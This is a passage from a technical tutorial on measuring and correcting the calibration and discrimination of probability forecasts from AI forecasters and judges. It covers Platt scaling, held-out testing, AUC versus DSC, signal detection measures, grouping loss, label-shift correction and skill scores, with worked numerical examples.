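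Several researchers fit separate corrections for different kinds of case. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) does so for clusters of programming tasks, because a single Platt curve would treat the errors as uniform across tasks. Smaller groups have fewer outcomes to fit, so *When Do Language Models Add Value?* takes a weighted average of each category's Platt parameters and those fitted to all questions. A category with n past outcomes gets a weight of n/(n + 50) on its own parameters, so with 50 outcomes the two sets count equally.

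Separate corrections for each source of questions don't always help. Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a version of Platt scaling with a different offset for each source. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, the gains were small, though slightly larger than those from ordinary Platt scaling. Neither method clearly improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score.

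### Testing on fresh outcomes

A correction always seems to help on the record used to produce it, even if it would make later forecasts worse. For the perfectly calibrated forecaster with 200 forecasts, replacing each forecast with its group's observed share seemed to improve the score from 0.20 to 0.19. On the next 200 questions of the same kind, those replacements would score 0.21 on average, because they include chance errors from the first record.

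The remedy is to fit the correction on some questions and score it on others. With a small record, cross-fitting works. Igoe and colleagues used it on their biological hypotheses, splitting each domain into two halves. They also refitted the correction in every bootstrap sample, so their intervals included the uncertainty of the fit.

A forecaster in use can learn only from questions that have already resolved, so splitting the data into training and test sets by date is more realistic than splitting it at random. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* fits each correction only to outcomes available at the time of the forecast. All forecasts on the same question also need to be in the same set. In Murphy's test, 200 questions about time series produced 591 outcomes, because many of the questions resolved at several dates. If one of a question's outcomes is in the test set and the others are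 in the training set, the correction is fitted to data that already contains most of the answer.

The comparison of corrected and original scores should be paired, and it is worth repeating for each large category, because a correction can improve the average score while making the scores in one category worse.

### The AIA Forecaster's correction

The AIA Forecaster, a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs, shows that a correction can help and that it can be hard to explain why. The system runs a language model, usually OpenAI's o3, ten times on each question with access to search. A supervisor model then examines disagreements among the runs, and a final step pushes the resulting probability away from 0.5.

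*AIA Forecaster* describes language models as too timid and suggests that training on human feedback probably makes them so. Asked whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later, the model calculated a more than 99% chance that the record would stand in any given week. It then considered unlikely ways it might be broken and answered 97%. For a bond index that had risen in about 61% of past months, it lowered its estimate from 62% to 60%. Both events happened, but the examples are weak evidence of timidity because an event with a 60% chance usually happens and 97% may have been reasonable for a whole month.

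People also shift their forecasts towards 0.5, though for a reason that may not apply to models. Yates asked 38 students and academics to forecast 20 college basketball games and rate their knowledge of the teams. They gave probabilities closer to 0.5 when they thought they knew less, but their self-rated knowledge was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (−0.007).

The better evidence that the system was underconfident is that its score improved when the researchers made its forecasts more extreme. They used Platt scaling with c = 0 and a = √3 (about 1.73), a value proposed in earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. This changes 0.6 to 0.67 and 0.9 to 0.98, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. They set the value in advance to avoid fitting it to the test questions.

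The table gives Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The uncorrected mean of the ten forecasts scored 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Learned from the other questions in the benchmark | Learned from a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

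The fixed correction lowered the score by 0.0064, or about 6%. Fitting the parameters on the same benchmark did little better. When the parameters came from a different benchmark, Platt scaling kept about half of its gain and isotonic regression about a seventh, which suggests that isotonic regression's more flexible curve had fit details that didn't transfer. The correction's contribution to the complete system is less certain. The system also scores 0.1076, but the supervisor had already reduced the score to 0.1125 without any correction, so the correction may have gained only 0.0049.

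Averaging, like human feedback in training, could cause the timidity, because forecasters with different information may each be calibrated while their average is too close to the base rate. *AIA Forecaster* also applied the correction to the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The best value of a for those medians was 1.72, even though superforecasters aren't trained on human feedback. The best value for the system was higher, at 2.27, so averaging may explain only part of its timidity.

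The correction makes forecasts worse when they aren't timid. It turns a calibrated 0.7 into 0.81, which adds 0.013 to the expected Brier score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later study partly by the same researchers, applied the same scaling to forecasts from GPT-5.1, and the score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Shrinkage, which pulls forecasts together, lowered it by 0.9%. These were single forecasts rather than averages of ten, so the result is consistent with averaging being the cause of timid forecasts, but the model and the questions also differed.

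## Testing whether the probabilities separate events from non-events

Perfect recalibration would lower B's score to 0.20 but A's only to 0.24, because A lacks discrimination. The usual way to examine discrimination is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which does not measure calibration.

### The ROC curve

Suppose a user flags every case with a probability above some threshold. The hit rate is the share of events that the user flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 flags B's upper group, which contains 30 of the 40 events and 20 of the 60 non-events:

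hit rate = 30/40 = 0.75

false alarm rate = 20/60 = 0.33

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. B's curve starts at (0, 0), where the user flags nothing, passes through (0.33, 0.75) and ends at (1, 1), where the user flags everything. A's curve is the diagonal, because every threshold flags either all of A's questions or none. A perfect forecaster's curve goes up the left edge and then along the top.

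The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random event received a higher probability than a random non-event. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(x⁺ > x⁻) + ½ P(x⁺ = x⁻)

Here x⁺ is the probability for an event and x⁻ the probability for a non-event. B's record contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of an event and a non-event. The event has the higher probability in 1,200 of them, the same probability in 1,000 and a lower one in 200, so the AUC is (1,200 + 500)/2,400 = 0.71. A's AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

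If B's probabilities change from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.2 and 0.6, the same questions still get the higher probability. A threshold between the two values gives the same hit rate of 0.75 and false alarm rate of 0.33, and the AUC stays at 0.71. The user may need to move the threshold, though, because one left at 0.7 would now flag nothing.

A recalibration that never decreases can't reverse the order of two cases, but it can tie them. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that it therefore leaves the ROC curve unchanged except through ties. Isotonic regression creates such ties. In the earlier example with five forecasts, the AUC was 5/6, or 0.83, and giving the one pair in the wrong order the same probability raised it to 0.92. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend drawing the ROC curve from the probabilities after isotonic regression, which makes it concave.

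A model can have a good AUC even when its probabilities are very poorly calibrated. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUC of 0.811 for telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones, but its expected calibration error was 33 percentage points. The study gave no AUC for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on one set of exam questions, because they made fewer than five errors. An AUC can also depend on a small share of the answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.53 to 0.68 for small models' numerical confidence, but the models gave less than the top confidence on only 3–13% of the answers.

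### Why AUC and DSC can disagree

AUC is the share of event/non-event pairs that the forecasts rank correctly. DSC, estimated earlier with isotonic regression, measures how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate. The two usually agree. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that, among the entries in a forecasting contest, AUC was strongly associated with DSC but only weakly with the Brier score.

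They can still rank two forecasters differently. Suppose a third forecaster, C, answers the same 100 questions. It answers 12 of them with a probability of 1, and all 12 events happen. It answers the other 88 with a probability of 0.32, and 28 of those events happen.

| Forecaster | AUC | DSC | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
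| C | 0.65 | 0.049 | 0.191 |

C has the lower AUC because 70% of its pairs are ties. But its 12 forecasts of 100% are 60 percentage points above the base rate, and DSC squares that distance.

The ROC curves of B and C cross. If the curves of two calibrated forecasters don't cross, the forecaster with the higher curve is better under every proper score, so AUC and DSC rank the two in the same order. Delong and Wüthrich prove a similar result for the Gini score, which is closely related to AUC, and show that the rankings can differ when the curves used to calculate the Gini score cross.

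Unlike AUC, DSC also depends on the base rate. Prati and Johari point out that AUC depends only on how the forecasts are distributed among events and among non-events. If B had the same hit rate and false alarm rate on questions where only 4% of the events happened, its AUC would still be 0.71, but its DSC would be about 0.001.

### Hand's objection to AUC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raised a more basic objection, which Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, restate. Suppose a false alarm costs θ and a miss costs 1 − θ. With a base rate of ȳ, the average loss is

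θ(1 − ȳ) · false alarm rate + (1 − θ)ȳ · (1 − hit rate)

If the forecasts are calibrated, the cheapest rule is to flag every case with a probability above θ. Costs are often unknown in advance, so an evaluator might average this minimum loss over many values of θ. AUC is equivalent to such an average, but each value of θ gets a weight equal to how often the forecaster states that probability:

average loss = 2ȳ(1 − ȳ)(1 − AUC)

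AUC therefore evaluates different forecasters at different values of θ. After recalibration, half of B's forecasts are 0.2 and half are 0.6, so its AUC reflects its losses at θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.6. C's AUC reflects its losses at θ = 0.32, with a weight of 88%, and at θ = 1, with a weight of 12%.

| Costs used for the average | B's average loss | C's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6, as in B's AUC | 0.140 | 0.116 |
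| 0.32 and 1, as in C's AUC | 0.116 | 0.168 |

AUC ranks B ahead of C because B's 0.140 is lower than C's 0.168. But at either forecaster's costs, the other one does better. Hand likened this comparison to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres. The Brier score avoids this problem because it weights all values of θ equally for every forecaster. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, also uses the same weights for every forecaster but gives less weight to extreme costs.

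Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) give the main reply in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They note that the objection doesn't affect the meaning of AUC as the chance of ranking a pair correctly. They also reject the assumption that users choose the best threshold, because the best threshold on past data may not be best on new data. If the threshold is instead the forecast for a randomly chosen case, and all costs are equally likely, the expected loss falls in a straight line as AUC rises, and the costs no longer depend on the forecaster.

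Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the mathematics but consider random thresholds unrealistic. For example, a doctor screening for a disease that affects one person in two million would never want to flag 90% of the population. But they agree that AUC is a coherent measure of how well the forecasts separate the two groups. AUC is therefore suitable for testing whether the order of the forecasts contains information, but DSC is a better guide to which forecaster would be more useful after recalibration.

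### Sensitivity and criterion

Hit rates and false alarm rates depend on how well the forecasts separate events from non-events and on how readily the user flags a case. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of human perception, separates these two influences. It assumes that each case produces some evidence, that events produce more on average than non-events, and that the observer flags a case if its evidence exceeds a criterion.

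Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for events and for non-events, in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies these formulas to language models deciding when to act. A positive c means that the model is cautious.

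For B, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.33) is −0.431, so d′ is 1.105 and c is −0.122. The negative c means that a threshold between B's two probabilities flags cases slightly more readily than a neutral criterion would. With the same d′ and a stricter criterion of 0.5, the hit rate would be 0.52 and the false alarm rate 0.15. B can't offer its users that choice because it states only two probabilities. (A later section covers the criteria of AI judges.)

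Assuming normal distributions with equal variance gives a smooth ROC curve through B's single point, with an area of 0.78. Joining that point to the ends of the curve with straight lines instead gives 0.71. We can't tell from B's record which area is closer to the truth, because the difference depends on how cases would rank within each of B's groups.

With several levels of confidence, one can test the assumption by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false alarm rate). The points should lie on a line with a slope of 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that a slope below 1 means the evidence varies more among events than among non-events. If the slope is s, an adjusted measure of sensitivity is

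dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [s · z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)]

which equals d′ when s is 1. AUC needs no assumption about the distributions.

d′ is also hard to use when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A threshold between C's two probabilities gives no false alarms, so its d′ would be infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction. The correction adds half a case to the number flagged and one case to the total. C's rates become 12.5/41 and 0.5/61, and its d′ becomes 1.89. This is well above B's d′, although C has the lower AUC, and it depends heavily on the added half case.

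### Missing information and lost information

Poor discrimination can have two causes. The input may lack the necessary information, as when a forecaster without web access has to predict an election from old polls. Or the input may contain the information, but the model's stated probability doesn't reflect it.

In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), one AI judge's confidence had an AUC of 0.839 for telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones on multilingual exam questions, but only 0.550 on one set of graded ratings. AUC can't show whether the rating task gave the judge less information or the judge made less use of the information it had.

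Kull and Flach's grouping loss, introduced in the previous section, is the cost of giving the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado interpret it as information lost between the input and the forecast. For each case, let x be the stated probability, r the event rate among all cases with that stated probability, and q the event rate among all cases with the same input. Because r is the average of q among cases with the same forecast, the expected Brier score splits exactly into three averages:

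BS = mean of (x − r)² + mean of (r − q)² + mean of q(1 − q)

These are miscalibration, information loss and the uncertainty that remains given the input.

For example, suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.5 to each of 100 answers, and 50 of them are correct. It is perfectly calibrated. But 50 of the answers show their working, and 80% of those are correct, compared with 20% of the rest. If nothing else in the input helps, the decomposition is

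BS = 0 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25

Recalibration would change nothing, yet a judge that took account of the working could score 0.16.

Even that 0.16 might be reducible, because it depends on the information the judge receives. Suppose the judge doesn't receive the examinee's past results, and these would split the 80% group into answers with chances of 90% and 70%, and the 20% group into answers with chances of 30% and 10%. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add a fourth term for this kind of missing information.

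| Part of the score | Value | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | Recalibration |
| Information lost from the input | 0.09 | A better model or prompt, or a second score |
| Information missing from the input | 0.01 | More evidence |
| Remaining uncertainty | 0.15 | Nothing in this example |

In real data q is unknown, but one can find a lower bound on the information loss. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) take cases with the same forecast, split them by some feature of the input and compare the event rates. If the forecast was 0.7 for every case in a group, and the event happens in 60% of one half and 80% of the other, the loss in that group is at least 0.01. It may be larger, because true probabilities can also differ within each half. Putting different forecasts in one bin makes the loss look larger than it is, because the estimate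 then includes differences that the forecaster did report. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract this excess and also correct for chance differences between the groups.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the method to the small model Mistral-7B. They asked it for people's birth dates and measured its confidence by how consistent its answers were. Its confidence was close to its accuracy overall and reasonably calibrated for American and French people, but badly miscalibrated for almost all groups of Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss was only about 2% of the Brier score. This estimate is a lower bound and an average over all the questions, so large errors in a small group may raise it only slightly.

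### Testing for useful information

A practical test is to add something to the forecast and see whether the score improves on new cases:

1. Fit a recalibration of the original probabilities on past outcomes.
2. On the same outcomes, fit a model that uses the original probability and one addition, such as a feature of the input, new evidence or a second model's probability.
3. Compare the two sets of corrected forecasts case by case on held-out outcomes.

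Unlike recalibration, the second fit can reorder the cases. In the judge example, adding a variable for whether an answer shows its working would lower the expected score from 0.25 to 0.16. Adding B's forecasts to A's would lower A's recalibrated score from 0.24 to about 0.20, while adding A's forecasts to B's would not lower B's score.

If adding a feature of the input improves the score, the original forecast had lost information. The same is true if adding the forecast of a second model that saw exactly the same input improves the score. If adding new evidence improves it, the input was incomplete. A failure to improve is harder to interpret, because some other addition might have helped, or there may have been too few past outcomes to fit the extra parameters reliably. Averaging two models' probabilities is a poor substitute for the second step, because averages can be too far from 0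 and 1.

The second score can also come from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the label from the model's internal activations. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that the probabilities a judge assigned to different ratings separated good answers from bad ones better than the single rating it gave. It also found that probes could extract information about quality that wasn't in those probabilities. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of 64 open-weight judges, a probe clearly beat the judges' own verdicts on pairs of answers designed to mislead them.

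These results suggest that judges lose usable information, but a probe also learns from the labels, so it may pick up patterns that the judges never recognized. In *Opening LLM Judges*, the probes' advantage remained after controls for superficial features of the answers. However, the advantage was largest where those features strongly predicted the human labels, and it mostly disappeared on rubric-based tasks where the features did not. To address this problem, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared its probes with similar predictors trained directly on the information in the prompt. It concluded that the models' internal beliefs about hidden facts in a game were more accurate than the beliefs they stated.

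### When events receive the lower probabilities

An AUC below 0.5 means that events tended to receive lower probabilities than non-events. Swapping B's two probabilities would change its AUC to 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 and its d′ to −1.105. Replacing each forecast x with 1 − x would then restore the original AUC and d′.

The swap leaves RES at 0.04 but reduces DSC to zero. RES doesn't depend on whether events are more or less frequent at higher forecasts, while DSC uses isotonic regression, which can't assign lower probabilities to higher forecasts. The forecasts still contain information, but no correction that preserves their order can recover it.

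Probabilities can also be informative when the AUC is exactly 0.5. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to three groups of 100 answers, of which 70%, 10% and 70% are correct, respectively. The three measures differ in this case.

| Record | AUC | RES | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B with its probabilities swapped | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0 |
| The judge with rates of 70%, 10% and 70% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

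So if RES is well above DSC, and each group is large enough that chance doesn't explain the gap, there is reason to look at the raw event rates.

Chance can also push an AUC below 0.5. For a forecaster with no discrimination and no ties, the standard error of the AUC with n₁ events and n₀ non-events is

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12 n₁n₀))

With 40 events and 60 non-events, the standard error of the AUC under chance is 0.06, so an AUC of 0.45 could easily be chance, but 0.29 is very unlikely to be. If the outcomes are coded correctly, the next step is to compute the AUC separately for each type of question. A model might, for instance, misread only questions about whether something will fail to happen. Reversing every forecast would then correct the forecasts on those questions but make the others worse.

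## Telling a base-rate shift from a change in the forecaster

A forecaster's Brier score, REL and RES can all get worse from one record to the next because the event has become rarer, even if the forecaster hasn't changed. Detecting this requires measures that don't depend on how common the event is.

### Two factorizations of one record

The earlier groupings of B's cases by forecast and by outcome correspond to two factorizations by Murphy and Winkler, where x is the stated probability and y is the outcome:

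p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x)

p(x, y) = p(x | y) · p(y)

Grouping by forecast gives the calibration–refinement factorization, and grouping by outcome gives the likelihood–base rate factorization. Either one describes B's record with three numbers.

| Factorization | B's three numbers |
|---|---|
| Calibration–refinement | B says 0.9 on 50% of questions; the event happens 60% of the time after 0.9 and 20% of the time after 0.1 |
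| Likelihood–base rate | 40% of the events happen; B says 0.9 for 75% of events and 33% of non-events |

Within one record, the calibration–refinement numbers can be calculated from the hit rate, false alarm rate and base rate, and vice versa. If the base rate changes, at least one of the calibration–refinement numbers must change too, but the hit rate and false alarm rate can stay the same.

Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, warns against comparing some common measures across different base rates. One is the false alarm *ratio*, the share of flagged cases in which the event does not occur. It is easily confused with the false alarm rate. B's false alarm ratio is 40%.

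### B on rarer events

Suppose B answers 200 new questions, and the event happens in only 20 of them. B still says 0.9 for three-quarters of the questions where the event happens and a third of those where it doesn't.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events | Non-events | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 125 | 5 | 120 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 75 | 15 | 60 | 20% |

Most of the measures change considerably.

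| Measure | Old record (base rate 0.4) | New record (base rate 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| UNC | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| REL | 0.05 | 0.186 |
| RES | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| False alarm ratio | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Hit rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False alarm rate | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.71 |

B treats events and non-events just as it did before, but there are now more non-events, so they make up more of the group that gets 0.9. Someone who saw only REL and RES would conclude that B had become much more overconfident and had lost most of its ability to separate cases, so these two terms can't show on their own whether the forecaster has changed. Dividing RES by UNC doesn't help, because that ratio also falls, from 17% to 7%.

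The Brier score rises by only 0.02, which is also misleading, because the 0.15 fall in UNC offsets most of the 0.17 that the changes in REL and RES add.

### Correcting for the new base rate

Bayes' theorem shows how much of the new miscalibration comes from the base rate. In terms of odds (the chance of the event divided by the chance of no event), it is

odds after forecast x = base-rate odds × p(x | event) / p(x | non-event)

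If the forecaster treats events and non-events as before, the last ratio is the same in both records. Only the base-rate odds differ, so with an old base rate of p and a new one of q,

new odds = old odds × [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

This is the prior correction. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for probabilities and notes that it is popular in credit risk, where lenders adjust default probabilities to a new portfolio.

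B's multiplier is (1/9)/(2/3), or 1/6. The odds for 0.9 fall from 9 to 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6, and 0.1 becomes 0.018. The new REL is

0.375 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.625 × (0.018 − 0.04)² ≈ 0.06

So about 0.126 of the 0.186 came from the shift, and the other 0.06 came from B's overconfidence. The split is approximate, because the same overconfidence accounted for only 0.05 on the old record. After the correction, the upper group's forecast is 40 percentage points too high, compared with 30 before.

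A cleaner test starts from the event rates in the old record, 20% and 60%, instead of B's stated probabilities. Dividing the odds of those event rates by six gives 4% and 20%, exactly the rates in the new record. The new base rate therefore explains the whole change in B's calibration.

A recalibration learned at one base rate can fail badly at another. Recalibrating B's forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.2 and 0.6, based on the old record, gives a Brier score of 0.16 on the new questions, much worse than the 0.09 from a constant forecast of 10%. Applying the prior correction to the recalibrated forecasts lowers the score to 0.084.

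Knowing the new base rate isn't enough to choose a correction because, as Tasche points out, many adjustments give forecasts with the right average. For example, multiplying B's recalibrated probabilities by 0.286 gives 0.057 and 0.171, which average 10% on the new questions, just as 0.04 and 0.20 do. But if 0.057 and 0.171 were the true event rates, B's AUC would be 0.65 instead of 0.71. Tasche shows that the AUC must stay the same when the assumption behind the prior correction holds. An unchanged AUC doesn't prove that the assumption holds, because the hit rate and false alarm rate could both have changed in ways that leave the AUC the same.

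### The assumption and its rival

The prior correction assumes that the distribution of forecasts for each outcome is the same in both records, which statisticians call *label shift*. The alternative assumption is that the event rate for each forecast is the same, but the mix of likely and unlikely cases differs. This is close to *covariate shift*, in which cases with the same input keep the same event rate.

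The two assumptions make different predictions. Suppose B's base rate falls from 40% to 30%.

| | Old record | Same behaviour given the outcome | Same event rate given the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions given 0.9 | 50% | 46% | 25% |
| Event rate after 0.9 | 60% | 49% | 60% |
| Event rate after 0.1 | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| Hit rate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| False alarm rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
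| AUC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

If the last column is right, B needs no prior correction, and applying one would change a correct 0.6 to 0.49. REL would still fall from 0.05 to 0.03, because B would use 0.9, its worst forecast, half as often. The rival assumption can't explain a fall in the base rate to 10%, since 20% of the events happen even in B's lower group.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that which assumption is more plausible depends on the direction of causation. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms. If a clinic sees more cases, the disease still produces the same symptoms, so discrimination should be stable while calibration changes. In prognosis, a patient's present condition causes the later outcome. If a hospital sees sicker patients, those in the same condition still face the same risk, so calibration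 should be stable while discrimination changes.

To test this, van Amsterdam used 1,170 studies that had checked heart-disease models on new patients. The relative change in AUC had a variance about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the studies were of diagnostic models, and there were no comparable data on calibration. Van Amsterdam also cites reviews in which the hit rates and false alarm rates of diagnostic tests did vary with how common the disease was.

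An AI forecaster's task usually resembles prognosis, because present conditions cause the event. For AI judges, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that the hit and false alarm rates stay the same when the base rate changes, because evaluators use the same judge and prompt throughout. They show that several methods of correcting a judge's pass rate become biased when the base rate changes. But using the same judge and prompt doesn't guarantee the same hit and false alarm rates. If more answers are correct because a stronger model wrote them, the remaining mistakes may be subtler, and the judge may pass a larger share of them. Lee and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption so that the judge's behaviour can depend on features such as the length of the answer, as well as on the true label.

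### Testing the assumptions with labels

With labelled samples from both periods, one can test for label shift by comparing the hit and false alarm rates, and test the rival assumption by comparing the event rates after each forecast. B's hit and false alarm rates are identical in the two records. The event rate after a forecast of 0.9 falls from 60% to 20%, a drop nearly five times its standard error, so the rival assumption clearly fails.

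The evidence that B's hit rate is unchanged is weaker because the new record has only 20 events, which gives the difference between the two hit rates a standard error of 12 percentage points. B's true hit rate could have fallen from 75% to 60% undetected. When events are rare, the number of events rather than the number of questions limits the precision of this test.

The choice of cases to label also affects what a researcher can measure. Labeling only the answers a judge passed shows how many of those are correct, but not the judge's hit rate. Collecting equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers gives valid hit and false alarm rates, but the judge's calibration will reflect an artificial base rate of 50%. A simple random sample avoids both problems.

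### Estimating the base rate without labels

If label shift holds, the forecasts alone can reveal the new base rate. B says 0.9 for 75% of events and 33% of non-events, so the share of questions that get 0.9 rises with the base rate. Solving for the base rate gives

q = (share given 0.9 − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

 = (0.375 − 0.333) / (0.75 − 0.333) = 0.1

The more general version of this method uses a table of predicted against true classes, known as a confusion matrix.

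Another method, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, uses the probabilities themselves. It is an expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, and Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe its steps:

1. Start with the old base rate as the estimate.
2. Apply the prior correction to every forecast, using the current estimate as the new base rate.
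3. Take the average corrected forecast as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

With B's recalibrated forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6, the estimate goes from 0.40 to 0.35, 0.31 and 0.28, and eventually reaches the correct 0.10.

Without recalibration, the method misses the shift entirely, because B's original forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 happen to average 0.4 on the new questions and the algorithm stops at once. Temperature scaling would make things worse. It turns B's forecasts into 0.3 and 0.7, which average 0.45, and the algorithm then raises its estimate to 0.80. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows a milder form of this problem in image classifiers, whose average predictions after temperature scaling differed systematically from the true class proportions. The recalibration needs to remove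 overall bias as well as exaggeration, as Platt scaling does.

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative that depends less on exact calibration. It counts the predicted classes of the most confident cases first, then works through the rest in order of confidence, correcting each with the class proportions counted so far. It beat EM on two standard image datasets, but it assumes the classifier is accurate and confident about most cases, and B is not.

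Estimates made without labels can be very imprecise, even with perfect recalibration. B's estimate of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.16 under a variance formula that Lee and colleagues use for judges, mostly because the false alarm rate was estimated from only 60 old non-events. Labelling a random sample of 50 new questions would give a standard error of about 0.04.

Unlabelled forecasts also cannot show that label shift is the right assumption. In the new record, 37.5% of the forecasts are 0.9. Under label shift, this implies a base rate of 10%. If the event rate had instead stayed at 60% after a forecast of 0.9 and 20% after the other forecast, it would imply a base rate of 35%. The questions may also not have changed, and B may just be forecasting 0.9 less readily than before.

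### Skill scores and the two islands

Evaluators often allow for the base rate by reporting a skill score, the proportional improvement over a reference forecast:

skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the reference)

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one that only matches the reference. If the reference is each record's base rate, B's skill score is −0.04 on the old record and −2 on the new one. The reference score is smaller on the new record, and dividing by it magnifies B's errors, so the skill score is no better than REL at showing whether B has changed.

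The reference can also be a long-run average, a rival system or, for AI forecasters, a prediction market's price. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that a skill score of 1 is usually unattainable, because some uncertainty remains however good the forecaster is. Skill scores are also biased in small samples. In one of Wheatcroft's examples, two systems predict a quantity with equally large random errors, so the skill score should be 0. Its expected value for n forecasts is instead −2/(n − 2), or −0.25 for ten forecasts. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two systems' scores, which does not have this bias.

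A more serious problem arises when a record combines categories with different base rates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where a day's weather can't be predicted beyond knowing the island's climate. In their simulation, each day's temperature was a random draw from the island's climate, and each forecast came from 100 more draws. The event being forecast was a temperature above zero. As the islands' climates moved apart, the skill scores for the two islands combined rose steadily, although no forecast contained any information about the day's weather.

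Suppose the event happens on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, and the forecaster always states the local rate. The Brier score is 0.09 on each island. But the overall base rate is 50%, so a reference that always forecasts that rate scores 0.25, and the skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. The combined AUC is 0.90, although it is 0.50 on each island.

Hamill and Juras offer several remedies:

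- Calculate the scores separately for each category with its own base rate. If a single number is necessary, average the skill scores or AUCs, weighted by the number of cases.
- Use each category's own base rate as the reference. On the islands the reference then also scores 0.09, and the skill score is zero.
- Choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median.
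- Check that a forecast of the local base rate gets a skill score of zero before scoring anything else.

The effect can be large in real data. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of American rain forecasts with the equitable threat score, which rates yes/no forecasts and gives random ones zero. The score was about 0.42 when they combined all locations, but about 0.28 when they averaged over six groups of locations with similar rainfall. They also warn that small categories give unstable skill scores, and that taking the base rate from the test data makes the reference forecast look too good.

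Even when the reference forecast uses local base rates, some categories influence the overall skill score more than others. Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, show that a category's contribution is its own skill score multiplied by its share of the cases and by the ratio of its reference score to the overall reference score. In one of their invented examples, two halves of a record have very different reference errors. Raising the skill score from 0.15 to 0.58 in the half with small errors lifts the overall score only from 0.09 to 0.13, while a similar improvement in the other half lifts it to 0.51. In an AI forecaster's record, a category of rare events could have just as little influence, because a constant forecast already scores well on it.

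### Weights and mixed questions

Forecasting tournaments add complications, which Merkle and Hartman address with data from a geopolitical tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Four systems updated their forecasts daily on 76 questions, which stayed open for an average of 118 days. A simple average of the daily scores would give more weight to questions that stayed open longer.

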